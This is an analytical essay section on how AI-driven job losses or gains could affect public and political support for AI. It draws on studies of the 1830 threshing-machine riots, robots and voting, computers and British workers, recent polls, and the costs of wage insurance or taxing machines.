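Freelance work is a natural place to look for early signs of these effects. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets but also involve more hours. The larger budgets could come from more work at the same hourly rate, so they are not evidence that freelancers with AI skills earn more per hour.

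## What each outcome means for public support of AI

Voters and governments can slow AI development, so what AI does to jobs and pay may affect how far developers can take it. Studies of how people reacted to threshing machines, industrial robots and office computers found that those who lost work, or feared losing it, were more likely to riot or vote for radical parties, while those whose pay rose were more likely to support the government of the day. Worry about AI and jobs has risen quickly since 2025, although AI has so far caused few layoffs.

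### Why a few losers can outweigh many winners

Suppose a company replaces 1,000 call-centre staff with the $10-an-hour machine from the earlier example. Each of them used to earn $27 an hour and can now earn $20, so each loses $14,000 over a 2,000-hour year. The company saves $34 million. If competition forces it to pass all of it on to 100 million customers, each customer saves 34 cents. The economy is $20 million a year richer, but hardly any customer will notice the saving, while every former employee has a good reason to campaign or vote over the lost income.

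Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) argue in *Political machinery* that workers who don't accept what the market gives them resist through politics, and that resistance is stronger when fewer people share the gains. Whether resistance succeeds also depends on who holds power. Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often banned labour-saving machines because they feared unrest. During the Industrial Revolution, British governments consistently sided with the owners of machines, and most workers had no vote.

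In the twentieth century, American telegraphers, telephone operators and longshoremen also lost their jobs to machines. Frey and colleagues point out that growing factories and better schooling let most workers move into better-paid jobs. That is true of workers as a whole, though many former telephone operators ended up in worse-paid work.

American workers today can vote, but few can stop an employer from buying a machine. A union helped Commonwealth Bank's staff reverse job cuts, but freelancers have no such union. Robots may also have weakened the unions that could have resisted them. Anelli and other researchers studied 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, because jobs moved from unionised industries to others.

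### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of an English farm labourer's winter income. Farmers began buying threshing machines in larger numbers after 1810. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker fivefold, and a water-powered one tenfold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

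In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to find out which of 9,674 parishes had machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

This comparison could mislead if farmers avoided machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. From this, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each additional recorded machine caused about 6.5 riots between 1830 and 1832, while the simple comparison gives about 0.4.

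The larger figure is the effect per recorded machine, and the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement. If the records include about one machine in nine, each recorded machine represents about nine, and the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine.

The soil method is good evidence that the machines caused riots if soil affected unrest only through them. Wheat parishes might have differed in other ways, such as how many labourers they needed in winter. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil was unrelated to population density, spending on poor relief or earlier riots. But riots were so rare before 1830 that the check on earlier riots is fairly weak.

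The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are weaker evidence.

The threshing machine may have come closer to replacing workers without raising productivity much than its output per worker suggests. It saved a lot of labour, but it lost money on oats and barley, so its total cost saving on wheat was probably modest. It also created little skilled work, since horses, women and boys could operate it.

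It is less clear that the riots held the technology back. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted, but the published version does not include that result.

### Robots and elections

Frey and colleagues compared exposure to robots with the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 US counties. They estimated how many new robots each area was exposed to between 2011 and 2015 from its mix of industries. Counties at the 75th percentile of exposure moved 1.3 percentage points further towards Donald Trump than those at the 25th. The gap shrinks to about 0.4 points after adjusting for demographics, trade and manufacturing jobs and comparing only counties in the same state. It is about 0.9 points when exposure is predicted from each area's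 industries in 1980, which later local slumps can't have influenced.

With this last estimate, Frey and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the election, if exposure to robots had hardly grown. The result is fragile because she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote, and only if exposure had grown 95% less than it did. If the 0.4-point estimate is right, the same calculation gives her only Michigan, and Trump still wins. Areas that made cars and metal goods in 1980 may also have turned to Trump for reasons unrelated to robots. The study is reasonable evidence that robots won Trump some votes, but only weak evidence that they decided the election.

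*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a bad measure of exposure to robots, because robots also hurt people who would once have found factory work and now can't. The paper instead estimated which jobs someone of that age, sex, education and region would probably have held before robots spread. It combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots.

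Bocconi University reports that people at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th. That is a large gap when average support for such parties was around 5%. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with democracy.

The measure depends heavily on education, sex and region, which also influence votes in many other ways, so the causal claim relies on differences in how fast robots spread across countries and years. The link remained after Anelli and colleagues adjusted for hostility to immigration, cultural traditionalism and exposure to globalisation. Stanig told PsyPost that automation is only one of many causes of the political change.

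*We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier paper on 14 countries, found that left-wing parties gained no support from the spread of robots, even though workers at risk of automation tend to want more redistribution. The paper suggests several reasons. Governments have had less money since the financial crisis, so promises to compensate workers who lose out are harder to believe. The main parties of left and right have moved closer together on welfare, and unions have become too weak to tie factory workers to the left.

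These votes don't necessarily express opposition to robots, because voters can't easily tell whether a machine or an import cost them their job. Some radical-right parties have, however, proposed taxing firms that adopt robots. Anelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people proposed laying off more immigrants when the layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a company restructuring. Anger about lost jobs could therefore bring down a government or tighten immigration policy without slowing AI.

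### Workers who gained from computers

Most research on the politics of automation focuses on people who lost out, but Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, followed British workers of all kinds between 1997 and 2017. They measured each industry's computer equipment and software per worker, and compared the same person at different times while that person stayed in the same industry. Fixed differences between people, such as family background, therefore can't explain their results.

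An additional £1,000 of this equipment per worker, which is a large change for most industries, had very different effects on different groups.

- University graduates earned about £770 a year more after tax. They became 0.6 points more likely to support the Conservatives and 1.5 points more likely to support whichever party was in power.
- Workers with no qualifications lost about £310 a year. Their support for the anti-EU party UKIP seems to have risen, but the estimate is very imprecise because this group was only about 4% of the sample.

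Gallego and colleagues count 61% of workers as winners and about 20% as clear losers. The remaining fifth saw no change in pay. To check whether British policy was driving both technology and votes, they used American investment in the same industries to predict British investment, and the results still held.

This is better evidence of cause and effect for individuals than the robot studies. But it mostly covers people who kept working, so it probably understates the reaction of those who lost their jobs. The political effects are also small, and workers could have become more content with the government without connecting their pay rise to computers.

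AI may not benefit graduates most, as computers did. The American occupations in which young people's employment has fallen behind since 2022 employ many graduates. If that continues, AI could turn graduates, who used to support the status quo, against it.

### Worries about jobs

In April 2025, 56% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce job opportunities. By March 2026 the share was 70%, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*. Over the same period, the share who feared that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that workers did not expect to lose their own jobs. The 2026 edition found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs.

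Other pollsters have found similar increases. Gallup found that the share of US workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year to 27% (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Brown and Rothschild (2026, *Concern about finding a job is spiking*) describe a sharp increase in the share of adults who are very concerned that people who want work can't find it. The Pew Research Center found that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern is rising among the young (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

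These fears have grown much faster than measured job losses. TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and work, blames alarming headlines in *AI & Jobs*. Of the 28 widely cited studies it reviewed, 13 reported or predicted significant displacement, 13 were inconclusive, and two predicted that new jobs would make up for any losses. Headlines may explain part of the worry, but young people are especially pessimistic, and economists have found the clearest fall in hiring among them.

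Fear alone can affect politics. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, summarises research finding that the radical right gained support mainly from people who feared losing their position, while people already in hardship became less interested in politics. If the same applies to AI, low layoffs will do little to prevent a political reaction.

It is harder to tell how many people would change their vote over AI. torre.news' *Americans concerned over AI amid cost-of-living crisis* reports a Blue Rose Research poll of 2,716 people, which found that anxiety about AI had grown faster in the past year than anxiety about any other issue. In the poll, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses. Prices may still matter more to voters, and 61% in the same poll said that their lives had become less affordable.

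### Safety, electricity and data centres

Some opposition to AI has nothing to do with jobs. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 65% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community. Their reasons included electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard. Nearly three in four Pennsylvania voters were also opposed in June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition to local data centres in early 2026, with 49% against, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Much of the difference is probably due to the neutral option.

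Residents who oppose a data centre often have more power to act on their concerns than workers who fear for their jobs, because local officials may have to approve the building. The company can also deal with the residents' complaint more easily, for example by paying for the additional power supply, without either side needing to settle what AI does to employment.

Worries about the dangers of AI are harder to separate from worries about work, since they follow similar party lines. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Annenberg asked employed people whether they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and 50% of Democrats, 41% of independents and 32% of Republicans said they did. The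 same people may hold both worries, or Democrats may think worse of AI in general.

The most restrictive proposals in Congress are mainly about dangerous AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause development of advanced systems, according to an article in Reason. Three other proposals, which the newsletter Transformer compared in December, would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. None of the four is law. Fear of job loss could help them pass, because people who expect to lose work to AI have little reason to defend it against people who think it is unsafe.

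### What compensation would cost

Governments could try to maintain public support for AI by compensating the people who lose from it. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages, usually for a limited time. The table shows what wage insurance would cost for the call-centre worker who loses $14,000 a year, and what would happen if the government taxed the machine at $5 an hour instead.

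| Cost of the machine per hour | Firm's saving per year | Share of the saving needed to replace half the lost pay | Share needed to replace all of it | Effect of a $5-an-hour tax on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $23 | $8,000 | 88% | 175% | Firm keeps the worker |
| $20 | $14,000 | 50% | 100% | Firm buys it; tax raises $10,000 a year |
| $19 | $16,000 | 44% | 88% | Firm buys it; tax raises $10,000 a year |
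| $10 | $34,000 | 21% | 41% | Firm buys it; tax raises $10,000 a year |

The worker loses the same amount in every row, but only the cheapest machine saves enough to compensate the worker fully and still give the firm a strong reason to buy it. If competition has already passed the saving on to customers, the government would have to fund the compensation by collecting ordinary taxes from them.

The same is true of the whole economy. In the earlier example, machines took over 5% of tasks at a 15% saving while the amount of capital stayed fixed. For every $100 of output before the change, workers lose about $4.50 in pay and owners gain about $5.30. Fully compensating workers would take 85% of the owners' gain, and would be impossible if taxing and paying out the money wasted more than 15 cents of each dollar. With the 90% saving, total pay rises, so the government would have to help only the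 groups that lost.

The tax on machines has an advantage where gains are low, because it stops firms from buying the $23 machine, which would make the economy poorer. But a tax of $9 an hour would also stop them from buying the $19 machine, which would make the economy richer, and officials can't easily tell the two kinds apart. They would also have to decide which software counts as a machine.

A general tax on income from capital avoids these problems but creates another. If investors insist on a fixed return, as in the long-run version of the task model, they respond to the tax by investing less, which lowers wages. Taxing unusually high profits, such as those of a company with few competitors, would do less damage. There is plenty of profit to tax. Roytburg reports that US corporate margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, although most of that profit did not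 come from AI.

Slower deployment also protects workers. A firm that loses a tenth of its staff each year to retirement and resignation can shrink by a quarter in about three years without laying anyone off. Waiting costs the economy $20,000 a year for each job that the $10 machine could do, and nothing for each job that the $20 machine could do. Because AI of a given quality is quickly getting cheaper, a firm that waits may also replace its staff with a much better machine, which leaves more money for compensation. But it risks falling behind rivals elsewhere that don't wait.

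None of these policies does much for young people whom firms never hire. Wage insurance can't replace part of a wage that someone never earned, and shrinking a workforce through resignations protects existing staff at the expense of newcomers. A subsidy for hiring people into their first job would reach them more directly.

### Support under each of the four outcomes

**Low-productivity substitution** would probably lose AI the most public support per dollar of added output. Displaced workers would lose as much as if a better machine had replaced them, while customers would see little change in prices and perhaps worse service. There would be almost no gains to compensate workers with. Restricting AI would also be cheap, since the machines would cost about as much as the workers they replaced.

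That argument is weaker if the losses are small or spread out. Acemoglu expects AI to take over about 5% of tasks in a decade, and the loss of telephone operators' jobs set off no revolt even though the gain was tiny. By contrast, the threshing machine took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and it caused the most unrest where they had little other work to turn to. People may also support AI for reasons other than cheaper office work. In April 2025 a Quinnipiac poll found that Americans expected it to help medical research, though by March 2026 they were divided about its effect on health care.

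**Highly productive automation** would leave enough money to compensate everyone who lost, so support would depend on whether governments did so. Many Americans seem to expect a version of this outcome in which they don't share the gains. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a survey of over 7,300 adults, who expect AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. Their overall view of AI scored 42 out of 100, where lower scores are more negative.

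Colantone is fairly optimistic about this case. He told Bocconi that firms that adopt robots are successful and so produce resources that governments could redistribute, whereas competition from imports destroyed whole industrial districts. But his research with Anelli and Stanig shows that robot adoption did not increase votes for the parties that promised redistribution. Some people also object to replacing workers however well it works. In a 2017 Pew survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs firms could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper.

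The losses would also be larger. The British workers who lost from computers typically lost a few hundred pounds a year. If unemployment reached the 10–20% that Amodei has warned of, a similar share of people would lose their whole wage. They would have strong reasons to vote for a halt to AI, which everyone who had grown richer would have strong reasons to oppose. I would expect bitter division rather than a steady decline in support.

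**Augmentation and new tasks** would be the best outcome for AI developers. Most workers would gain, as most British workers did from computers, and fewer losers would need compensation. However, people whose pay rose because of computers became more supportive of the government, and there is no evidence that they became keener on computers. The same may happen with AI. Voters who use it happily at work could still oppose a data centre near their home or want strict rules for the most dangerous models. These gains would remove one reason to restrict AI, but few people would campaign for it as a result.

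**Slow change** could still reduce public support for AI, even though few people would lose or gain much. In polls, worry about jobs rose sharply in 2025 and 2026 while layoffs stayed low. As long as company leaders predict mass unemployment and blame AI for job cuts, people can turn against it before it affects them.

Those fears could also fade if the predicted losses don't come. Americans are still less than half as likely to think their own job is at risk as to expect fewer jobs overall, and people learn more about their own workplace than about the national economy. Slow change would give governments several years to set up wage insurance or hiring subsidies before many people need them, but it would also give them less reason to do so.
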